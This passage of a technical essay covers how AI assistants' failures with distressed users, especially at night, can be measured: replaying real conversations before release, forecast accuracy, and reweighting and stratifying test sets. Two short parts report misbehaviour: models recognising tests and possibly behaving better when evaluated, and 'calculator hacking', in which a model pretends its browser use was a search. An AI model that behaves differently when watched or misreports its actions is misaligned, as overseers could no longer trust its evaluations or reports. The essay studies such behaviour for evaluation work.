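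Alcohol is probably the most serious omission, because it is present much more often in suicides at night than in those during the day. *Safe for Whom?* includes a question about how to tell whether drinking is becoming a problem, but a sober person could ask that during the day. A drunk user might write less clearly, change their mind within a few messages or forget advice the chatbot just gave. Whether models handle this badly is an open question that simulated users could help answer.

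Designers would also need to combine these circumstances. Within each level of suicide risk, Belli and colleagues assigned the other characteristics randomly and independently. If a designer added exhaustion, drinking and isolation this way, each to 30% of the invented users, only about 3 in 100 would have all three. Late at night the three may occur together far more often, because someone who can't sleep may drink while everyone else is in bed. Only records of real conversations could show how often.

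## Replaying real conversations before a release

A company that runs an AI assistant has records of real conversations, which benchmark designers lack. In a deployment replay, the company takes those conversations and has a new model write the next response. The test then includes users' real circumstances, such as exhaustion and drinking, as often as they occurred. OpenAI announced its version, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026). The details are in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

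### How Deployment Simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed account identifiers and identifying details. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection.
2. The new model receives the conversation up to and including the selected message, and writes the next response. OpenAI discards everything that came later in the original conversation.
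3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking.
4. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each new response against fixed criteria for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses that fail is the forecast.
5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the new model's real responses and compares the result with the forecast.

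For example, if a user wrote five messages one evening and OpenAI selects the fourth, the new model receives the first three messages with the old model's replies, then answers the fourth.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These covered four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, three of which are especially relevant to people in distress: giving unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide, reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and encouraging harmful dependence on the assistant.

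### Models that recognise tests

One reason to replay real conversations is that models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

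A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while answering, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of tests designed to tempt a model into scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

The conventional tests in this comparison covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating, but not mental health. GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise them mostly from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. A simulated user who writes believably about suicide may be harder to spot, so the results don't show how often models recognise mental-health tests. Either way, replay avoids most of the risk of recognition because the user's words are real.

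### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues report that replay correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Forecasts based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models fail, were right in 54%. Because there were only 13 cases, replay's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 64%. Those cases include only misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, in categories that both methods cover. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging-prompt forecasts in 16.

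None of the 13 cases involved self-harm, because the self-harm failure rate never changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next. Replay and the challenging prompts each predicted the direction of two of the three smaller changes in self-harm. The comparison did not cover delusional beliefs or emotional reliance.

Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, according to OpenAI. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. For the three kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to distress, the GPT-5.4 results were as follows, in failures per 100,000 responses:

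| | Forecast from replay | Previous model's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |

In all three rows, the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor was more accurate than replay. Replay did better than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and the researchers' planned statistical test found no overall advantage for replay.

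The errors in the first two rows could be due to chance. If OpenAI replayed about 200,000 conversations for this forecast, the self-harm figure is based on only about 11 failures. The error for emotional reliance is more serious, because the forecast was slightly below the previous model's rate and the real rate rose to two and a half times that rate.

OpenAI finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the research team had looked at the results. It made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively. The figures therefore show how well the method can work, but they are weaker evidence about forecasts that a company must rely on before a release.

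All these rates also depend on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly failed one response in 50,000 for self-harm, that would add 2 failures per 100,000, more than half the rate measured for GPT-5.4.

### Night-time messages in a random sample

A random sample drawn from whole days contains night-time messages in their true proportion, so OpenAI doesn't need to correct for the hour to estimate the daily average. If 10% of eligible messages arrive at night, a sample of 200,000 will contain about 20,000 of them, and rarely over 300 more or fewer. The sample is proportional for any definition of night and for users in every time zone.

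Williams and colleagues list the period each model's sample covers, from two weeks for GPT-5.4 to about three months for GPT-5. They don't mention limiting the samples to certain hours. They chart failure rates by week but not by hour, so their results don't show whether ChatGPT fails more often at night.

The proportion is correct only for eligible messages. OpenAI left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats and users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. Leaving out business accounts probably raises the share of night-time messages, because people use assistants less for work at night. Leaving out Temporary Chats could remove some of the most sensitive conversations, since people may choose them when they don't want a record.

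The mix of messages can also change between the sample and the release. OpenAI based its GPT-5.4 forecast on conversations from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the Christmas holidays, and checked it against conversations from 12 to 26 March. Williams and colleagues warn that seasonal changes, world events and new features can make past conversations a poor guide to future ones. A long sampling period partly protects against seasonal effects, while a recent one is closer to the conversations the new model will have. The researchers chose long periods but later concluded that recent data might have been better.

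To find out how much the mix mattered, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own period of use. Comparing these responses with its responses to the older messages isolates the effect of the changed mix, while comparing them with its real responses isolates the effect of differences between the test software and the live service. These software differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

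A seasonal change in late-night use alone would probably have little effect on the daily average failure rate. If failures are twice as common at night and the night's share of messages rises from 10% to 12% during the holidays, the overall failure rate would rise by less than 2%, far less than the typical forecast error.

### Failures too rare to find

OpenAI says its replay experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The sample size sets this limit. A failure at exactly that rate would appear once, on average, in a sample of 200,000 messages, and would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

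Williams and colleagues set a stricter threshold for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. To be almost certain to occur ten times, a misbehaviour would need a true rate of about one in 35,000, which would produce 20 occurrences on average.

Night-time failures in acute-risk conversations could easily fall below the one-in-200,000 floor. Suppose 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, the model fails in 5% of its responses to them, and 18% of those failures happen at night. The share of all messages that lead to a night-time failure of this kind is then:

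0.0005 × 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.0000045, or about one in 220,000

If night accounts for 10% of all messages, the same failures make up about one in 22,000 night-time messages. A sample drawn only from the night would therefore probably find several:

| | Random sample of 200,000 | Night-only sample of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time messages | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected night-time failures | 0.9 | 9 |
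| Chance of finding none | 41% | About 0.01% |

The 18% is an assumption, because nobody has published the share of an assistant's failures that occur at night. It is close to the share of suicidal-ideation calls to the Yorkshire ambulance service that came between midnight and 6 a.m., and to the share of suicides in the American records that occurred between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. The 10% is close to the share of ChatGPT conversations that took place between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. among the less depressed people who donated their histories.

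Small changes to these numbers can move the result across the floor. If the model instead failed as often as GPT-5.4 did on self-harm, 3.7 times per 100,000 responses, night-time failures would occur in about one in 150,000 messages, just above the floor. A larger random sample would also help, since the 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's period would contain about three night-time failures at the rate in the example.

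Finding a few failures is much easier than showing that the failure rate is higher at night. In the example, responses fail about twice as often at night as during the rest of the day. A sample of 200,000 messages from the night would contain about nine failures, and a sample of the same size from the rest of the day about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An evaluator would need roughly 1.1 million messages from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

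Selecting messages by topic would be far more efficient than selecting them only by hour. If software could pick out night-time messages with signs of suicidal thinking, and the model failed in 5% of its responses to them, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 failures. However, the software would miss some of these messages, and the model might fail most often on those, because both have trouble recognising vague hints of suicidal thinking. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include more conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the bias, a form of stratified sampling.

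### What happens after the response

Replay ends after the new model's response, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. As with the benchmarks, a kind response can pass the grader even if it would keep the user talking until 4 a.m.

The earlier replies in the conversation also come from a different model. A user's fourth message is partly a reaction to the old model's first three replies, and the user might have written something else to the new model. Such differences can affect safety. In the SIM-VAIL tests with simulated users, replacing a single concerning reply made later exchanges safer.

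Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This supports using single responses to estimate how often a model misbehaves. But the forecasts cover the model's responses, not the user's wellbeing, so the later conversation may still matter for someone in distress.

### Whether outsiders can do the same with public data

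Outside evaluators can't replay private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether the public WildChat collection could take their place. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response for 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, versus 50% for guessing.

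This result is better than one might expect from conversations that were two to three years old, but individual forecasts could be far off. In a related analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The conversations were also short. About two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. WildChat is therefore poorly suited to studying failures that develop over a long night-time conversation.

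Neither analysis divided the results by hour, and 100,000 conversations would be too few to do so. At the rates in the example above, a sample of that size would contain two or three failures in response to suicidal messages, and probably none at night.

A larger release, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, has enough information for an hourly analysis. It contains about 4.7 million conversations up to July 2025 and records the time of each response in Coordinated Universal Time. The logs are accurate to the second, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times. The release also includes the user's country and state, which the collectors inferred from the IP address, so an analyst could convert most timestamps to local time. However, some records lack a state, and some American states span two time zones.

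If WildChat had the same rates as the example, the full release would produce about 21 night-time failures. The real number could be much lower, because people who have agreed to share their conversations may avoid discussing a crisis. The openly available version is even less suitable because it excludes every conversation that OpenAI's moderation software or a second filter flagged as potentially harmful. The moderation software flags messages about self-harm, so the filtering probably removed many of the acute-risk conversations. Researchers who want the full version have to explain in detail why they need it.

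WildChat also makes it hard to compare the same person's messages by day and by night. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies how people's use of assistants changes over time, treated each scrambled internet address as one user. After removing addresses that many people probably shared, it had about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of 1.4 each.

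## Calculating risk by hour and reweighting a test set

A random sample of real conversations includes daytime and nighttime conversations in the right proportions. Most evaluators instead have a fixed set of test conversations, often with few or none from the night. They can sometimes correct for this by reweighting, which means counting some items more than others to match a target mix. Whether the correction changes the result depends on which part of the risk varies with the hour.

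### Expected failures by hour

The expected number of failures in a day is a sum over its hours:

Expected failures = Σ Nₕ × qₕ × fₕ

Nₕ is the number of conversations in hour h, qₕ is the share of them that are acute-risk, and fₕ is the failure rate in those acute-risk conversations. Σ means adding up the results for all hours.

Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, 10% of them at night (23:00 to 04:59 local time). Acute-risk conversations make up 0.3% of nighttime conversations and 0.15% of daytime ones. These shares are invented, since no company has published the real ones.

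| | Night | Day | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Acute-risk conversations | 300 | 1,350 | 1,650 |
| Failures if the rate is 5% at both times | 15 | 67.5 | 82.5 (5%) |
| Failures if the rate is 15% at night and 5% by day | 45 | 67.5 | 112.5 (6.8%) |

In the first case, the failure rate is 5% however the evaluator weights the hours, even though acute-risk conversations are twice as common at night. In the second case, a test with only daytime conversations would give a failure rate of 5% when the true rate is 6.8%. Weighting by hour therefore changes the overall failure rate only if the rate differs by hour within the cases tested.

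With two strata, meaning two groups of conversations, the error in an unweighted test is a product of two differences:

Error = (night share in the test − night share in deployment) × (night failure rate − day failure rate)

Both shares refer to acute-risk conversations. For the daytime-only test, the error is (0 − 0.18) × 10 percentage points, or about −1.8 points. The error is zero if either difference is zero.

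The number of failures can vary by hour even when the failure rate is constant. In the first case, an analyst who applied the daytime acute-risk share to the whole day would expect 1,500 acute-risk conversations and 75 failures, which is 9% too few.

In the second case, 60% of the failures still happen during the day, so a developer who fixed only the night-time problem would leave most of them in place. But a night-time conversation is six times as likely as a daytime one to be an acute-risk conversation with a failure, because both the share of acute-risk conversations and the failure rate are higher at night. The roughly fivefold night-time suicide risk per person awake can't replace any of these terms, since it describes deaths in a population and not messages or responses.

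Figures from different sources may not fit together in the formula. OpenAI measured 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. If all of these occurred in the 0.05% of messages that show signs of suicidal thinking, the failure rate in those messages would be 7.4%. Yet Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 failed on only 1.3% of OpenAI's difficult self-harm prompts. The model is unlikely to fail more often in ordinary conversations than on difficult prompts. More probably, some of the failures were responses to people who showed no signs of suicidal thinking, or the grader wrongly flagged some responses, or the 0.05% estimate from 2025 was out of date.

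Estimated risk also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the failure probability to estimate how many failures a model will cause. Of the two models it compares on this point, Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1% of its responses but produced almost no gibberish, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1%. The gap between their failure rates therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a safety failure.

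### Adding severity

A response that misses a vague hint is less serious than one that encourages someone to act on a suicide plan. To account for this, an evaluator can add a severity term:

Expected harm = Σ Nₕ × qₕ × fₕ × sₕ

Here sₕ is the average severity of the failures in hour h. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, similarly recommend multiplying failure rate, prevalence and severity, but they do not include the hour. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

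In one example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 19.4% of sexual-content prompts in an existing benchmark. They multiplied these rates by how common each topic is in WildChat and got about one failure in 91,000 queries for self-harm and one in 87 for sexual content. Failures on sexual content are about 1,000 times as frequent, but prevalence alone doesn't measure how harmful they are. Refusal is also a poor standard for self-harm, because flatly refusing to talk to a suicidal person can itself be a failure.

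Evaluators disagree widely about how much more a severe failure should count than a mild one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for medical consultations, weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. For teenagers' mental-health conversations, Yu and colleagues use 0.1, 0.4 and 1, based on expert judgement. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which tests answers about building rules, uses 1, 2 and 3.

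The choice can change which part of the day looks worse. Suppose that in the second case, 20% of the 45 night-time failures and 5% of the 67.5 daytime failures are severe, and the rest are mild.

| Scale | Value of one severe failure | Night's share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No severity weights | 1 mild failure | 40% |
| Building rules | 3 mild failures | 46% |
| Teenagers' mental health | 10 mild failures | 56% |
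| Medical consultations | 24 mild failures | 63% |

If the mix of mild and severe failures were the same at both times, night's share would be 40% on every scale. The test of building rules was close to this case. Its severity weights changed the error rate by only about 4%, out of a possible 17% or so, because errors were barely more common on the most serious questions.

The medical benchmark's designers chose its weights by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. That is a reasonable way to choose a scoring rule, but it gives no evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. An evaluator who reports expected harm by hour should therefore also report the unweighted failures.

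A high total can also come from heavy use alone. In the teenagers' example, Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts was 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimate assumes that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers and Claude 3%, a ratio of about 20, so the potential harm per conversation was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. Similarly, the hour with the most expected harm may just be the busiest.

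### Reweighting an existing test

Post-stratification is the simplest way to correct a test after running it:

1. Divide the test items into strata, such as night and day.
2. Calculate the failure rate in each stratum.
3. Multiply each rate by that stratum's share of acute-risk conversations in deployment.
4. Add the results.

Suppose a test has 1,000 acute-risk conversations, 50 of them (5%) at night. If the model fails in 15% of the night conversations and 5% of the others, the unweighted failure rate is 5.5%. In the example deployment, 300 of the 1,650 acute-risk conversations are at night, or 18%. Post-stratification therefore gives 0.18 × 15% + 0.82 × 5%, or 6.8%. Using night's 10% share of all conversations by mistake would give 6.0%.

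*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses this procedure for a different problem. The researchers rewrote benchmark questions in various writing styles and kept only the versions that preserved the meaning. Since this filtering could leave too many easy questions, they sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and gave each group its original share of the score.

Importance weights do the same thing item by item. Each item's weight is its probability in the deployment distribution divided by its probability in the test:

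wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

In the example, a night item has a weight of about 3.6 (0.18 / 0.05) and a day item about 0.86 (0.82 / 0.95). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed items, divided by 1,000. With two strata, this gives the same answer as post-stratification, but importance weights can also combine several characteristics, such as hour, topic and length.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few items have a large influence. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision. The statistician Leslie Kish's approximation for it is:

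Effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the 1,000-item test, this comes to about 730. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, note that the approximation works well only if the weighting variable is weakly related to the outcome. If the failure rate is 5% at both times, 730 is correct. If the night rate is 15%, the true figure is closer to 540, because the 50 heavily weighted items also have the most variable results.

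Reweighting is therefore worthwhile only if it removes more error than it adds. It is worthwhile with a night rate of 15%, because it removes an error of 1.3 percentage points while raising the standard error, a measure of random error, from 0.72 to 1.09 points. If the rate is 5% both day and night, there is no error to remove, and reweighting only makes the result noisier. For this test, the two effects cancel out when the night rate is about 10%, twice the daytime rate.

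Very large weights can make an estimate unreliable. If the test had only one night item, its weight would be about 180, and a failure on it would raise the reported failure rate by 18 percentage points. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes the common safeguard of drawing part of the sample from the original distribution. If at least a tenth of the test is sampled randomly from deployment, no item can have a weight above 10.

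Weights based on a poor guess about where a model fails can also make an estimate worse. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried using a weaker model's uncertainty to choose which questions to grade, then correcting with importance weights. Across four benchmarks, this was no better than choosing questions at random. When the weaker model was confident about a question that the stronger model found difficult, the question was unlikely to be sampled but had a huge weight if it was.

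### Choosing the number of night items in advance

An evaluator who is still building a test can avoid large weights with stratified sampling, which means deciding how many items to draw from each stratum and then drawing them at random within it. In proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the test equals its share of the deployment. Of 1,000 acute-risk items, 182 would come from the night.

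Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, takes more items from strata with more variable results:

nₕ = n × Wₕσₕ / Σ Wₖσₖ

Wₕ is the stratum's share of the deployment, and σₕ is the standard deviation of its results. For a pass/fail test, σₕ is √(fₕ(1 − fₕ)). This is about 0.36 at a failure rate of 15% and 0.22 at 5%, so the night should get about 267 of the 1,000 items.

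The next table compares these designs for the second case, in which the true failure rate is 6.8%.

| Design of the 1,000-item test | Night items | Expected result | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime only | 0 | 5.0% | 0.69 |
| Too few night items, unweighted | 50 | 5.5% | 0.72 |
| Too few night items, reweighted | 50 | 6.8% | 1.09 |
| Random sample | About 182 | 6.8% | 0.80 |
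| Proportional allocation | 182 | 6.8% | 0.79 |
| Neyman allocation | 267 | 6.8% | 0.77 |

The last two designs need the evaluator to weight each stratum by its share of the deployment, though in proportional allocation the weights all equal one. Neyman allocation barely improves on proportional allocation, which would need only about 5% more items to be as precise.

Neyman allocation also requires failure rates that the evaluator doesn't know before the test. A two-stage procedure, described in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), estimates them from a pilot:

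1. Grade a few items from every stratum, such as ten.
2. Estimate each stratum's success rate as (successes + ½) / (items + 1). The added half prevents an estimated standard deviation of zero when all ten items pass.
3. Calculate the standard deviation from that rate.
4. Divide the remaining items between strata in proportion to the number of ungraded items times the standard deviation.

Ten pilot items are too few when failures are uncommon. In the example, the pilot has a 36% chance of finding no more failures at night than by day, even though the true night rate is three times as high. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which noisy pilots made Neyman allocation less efficient than sampling equal numbers from each stratum. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes updating the allocation as results arrive. That seems unnecessary for night and day, since even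 knowing the failure rates exactly would save only about 5% of the items.

Liu and colleagues got larger gains by stratifying on difficulty. They had a weaker model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed in meaning, and graded more questions from the groups with more disagreement. With 70 graded questions, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. Over a range of test sizes, it reduced the grading needed by an average of 23%. They used exam-style questions with known answers, so the gains may differ for rare safety failures. A safety evaluator could similarly use an older model's failures to decide where to test a new one most heavily.

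### Detecting a difference between night and day

An evaluator who wants to compare night with day can calculate in advance how many items that takes. For equal numbers of items from each stratum, the approximate number needed per stratum is:

n = 7.85 × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no difference (a 5% significance level).

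| Day failure rate | Night failure rate | Items needed per stratum | Effect on the daily rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | About 2,200 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 15% | About 140 | 1.8 |

The last column shows how much the night raises the daily rate in the example deployment. A difference of two percentage points takes about 4,400 items to detect but hardly changes the daily rate, so someone who needs only that rate could reasonably ignore it. A difference large enough to matter is much easier to detect, but the original test, with 50 night items, would have only about a 50% chance of detecting even the gap between 5% and 15%.

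The example assistant has 300 acute-risk conversations a night, so its developer could collect 2,200 in just over a week if its software detected every one. The developer of an assistant with the same proportions but only 1,000 conversations a day would need about 20 years.

These calculations assume that the items are independent, and they can be far off when items are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. A test would need about nine times as many items to make up for that. Messages from the same distressed user are related in a similar way, so 2,200 messages from a few hundred people could be far too few.

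Miller divides the random error into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the variation between answers to the same question. Having the model answer each message several times reduces only the second part. An evaluator who collects 100 answers to each of 50 night-time messages still knows little about how the model would answer other night-time messages.

Comparing all 24 hours with one another produces 276 pairs, and about 14 of them would show a difference at the 5% level even if the failure rate never changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, can correct for all the comparisons in an analysis, including those the analyst might prefer not to report. It is simpler to choose one definition of night before looking at the results. If the question is only whether the model reacts to a stated time, paired prompts that differ only in that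 time need fewer items.

### Estimating rare failures in single conversations

The methods described so far select conversations. Other methods hold one conversation fixed and estimate how often the model would fail if it answered the same message thousands of times.

A model's answers to the same request can vary widely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one. A test with one response per request can therefore miss failures that will occur when millions of people use the model.

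Grading 10,000 responses to every message would be expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling:

1. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely.
2. They collect responses from this unsafe version.
3. They give each response a weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.
4. They average the weights of the harmful responses, counting the others as zero.

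If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response gets a weight of 0.01. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

Estimating failure rates with an unsafe version of the model can go badly wrong if that version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that such failures get extremely large weights and can make the estimate collapse. Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid using a second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Their method pauses partly written responses and uses signals from inside the original model to continue more of those that seem to be heading towards a failure.

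These methods could measure the failure rate for one night-time message very precisely, but they don't measure how often people send such messages. Angell and colleagues found that harmless changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator would therefore need to test many different night-time messages before drawing conclusions about the night as a whole. The methods also need access to the model's internals or word probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack.

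### What weights cannot repair

Weighting can't add conversations that are missing from the test. In the daytime-only test, a night item's weight would be 0.18 divided by zero. The same problem can arise within a stratum. If all 50 night items come from sober users, a weight of 3.6 only makes sober night-time users count for more. The weighted result then looks representative because the hours match actual use, even though the test leaves out night-time users who have been drinking.

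The target shares may also be wrong. In the example, the daily failure rate would be 6% if 10% of acute-risk conversations happened at night, and 8% if 30% did. An evaluator who doesn't know the true share can report this range instead of a single figure.

Even correct shares and failure rates can go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the failure rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.

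Mixing time zones makes the difference between strata look smaller than it is. Suppose an analyst uses server time, so half of the 300 conversations labelled as night really took place during the user's day, and 150 night-time conversations are labelled as day. The failure rate would then appear to be 10% at night and 6.1% by day, instead of 15% and 5%. The daily rate would still be 6.8%, since the errors only move conversations between strata. But detecting the smaller difference would take about 760 items per stratum instead of 140.

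Shift workers create a similar problem even when the local time is correct. For a nurse who regularly works nights, 3 a.m. may be the middle of an ordinary shift, while someone still awake at noon after a night shift may be exhausted. If failures depend on how tired the user is, classifying users by the hour gets both of them wrong. This makes the hour a worse guide to which conversations are likely to go wrong, though it doesn't bias the daily failure rate as long as the test includes such people in the right proportion.

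### Weighting by content, session length or user group

Evaluators can weight by many characteristics besides the hour. Little and Vartivarian studied surveys with nonresponse and concluded that a weighting variable reduces bias only if it relates both to who responds and to the answers, and that how well it predicts the answers matters most. For a safety test, this means choosing characteristics that predict failure and differ between the test and the deployment.

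| Characteristic | Evidence that it predicts failure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of day | No published failure rates by hour | Needs the user's local time |
| Content | Large differences between simulated users with different conditions | Needs software that recognises each kind of conversation |
| Session length | Concerning behaviour increased over simulated conversations | A new model may change how long people stay |
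| User group | The same advice was less safe for vulnerable users | The company may not know who is vulnerable |

Content is usually the best variable to stratify by. Suppose the model in the second case also fails in one in 100,000 of its other conversations, and an evaluator wants to estimate the failure rate across all million daily conversations. With Neyman allocation, stratifying by hour would require about 11% fewer items than a random sample for the same precision. Stratifying by whether a conversation is acute-risk would require about 90% fewer, assuming software could identify acute-risk conversations perfectly.

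Changing the mix of content often moves a model's score without changing its rank. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) took 15 models' results on a test covering 57 academic subjects and weighted the subjects in three ways. The scores changed, but the ranking did not. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compared scoring an image's safety with one selected prompt to averaging a model's scores over several prompts. It reduced the share of unsafe images in two tests from about 40% to as little as 5%. At 5%, averaging was clearly better in 12 of 14 comparisons on one measure. On a second measure, averaging was clearly better in 10 and the single prompt in the other four.

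*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends using usage logs to set the weight of each subject or task. In its basic theoretical model, a benchmark that weights every area equally makes average reliability look twice as good as it is for users, who spend more of their time in the areas the AI handles worst. But the choice to match real use can also favor some models over others. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test of mostly safe requests rewards permissive models, while one of mostly unsafe requests rewards cautious ones.

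Session length is easy to measure and probably important for users in distress. But 68% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use only single exchanges, so they contain no long conversations to reweight. The new model can also change how long sessions last. If it keeps people talking for longer, weights based on the old model's session lengths will be wrong, and the longer sessions may be part of the harm.

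The safety of advice depends on who receives it. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, a grader who knew the user's circumstances scored health advice about one point higher for moderately vulnerable users than for the most vulnerable. A single average would depend heavily on the mix of users the evaluator assumed. Reporting a score for each group avoids that assumption and shows developers that the most vulnerable users get the least safe advice, even if those users are a small share of the total.

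The hour may partly stand in for these other characteristics. In the earlier example of sober and drunk users, the failure rate rose at night only because more users had been drinking. Weighting the results by the share of users who were drunk would give the correct daily rate without any information about the hour, whereas weighting by hour would do so only if the test had the right proportion of drunk users at each time.

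An evaluator can check whether the hour matters beyond other characteristics by comparing night and day failure rates within groups of similar conversations, such as long conversations in which the user has a suicide plan and has been drinking. If the rates in each group are about the same, weighting by those characteristics is enough. If they differ, the groups are probably missing something about night-time conversations, and reading the failures would be a good way to look for it.

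## Testing whether the stated time changes a model's answers

If a model fails more often at night even in conversations that look alike, the stated time itself may be affecting its answers. An evaluator can check this by giving the model the same conversation twice, changing only the stated time. The result applies to a real product only if the test presents the time to the model the same way the product does, and companies publish little about how their products do this.

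### How a model learns the time

A language model has no clock of its own. It can learn the time in several ways:

- The company's software puts it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message.
- The model calls a tool, such as a small program that returns the current time.
- The user's phone or browser sends its local time or time zone along with the message.
- The user mentions it, for example by writing that it is 3 a.m. and they can't sleep.

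A date and a time zone are not enough to work out the hour. According to DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?*, the company's chat service sends Anthropic and OpenAI the current date and the user's time zone. These alone may show that the user is in Chicago on a Tuesday, but not whether it is noon or 3 a.m. there. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* also lists the current time zone among the data that Apple devices send to ChatGPT with a request.

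A company can record information that its model doesn't receive. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists users' time zones and the dates and times of access among the data the company collects. OpenAI could therefore calculate failure rates by local hour even if ChatGPT was never given the hour.

### What the leading assistants receive

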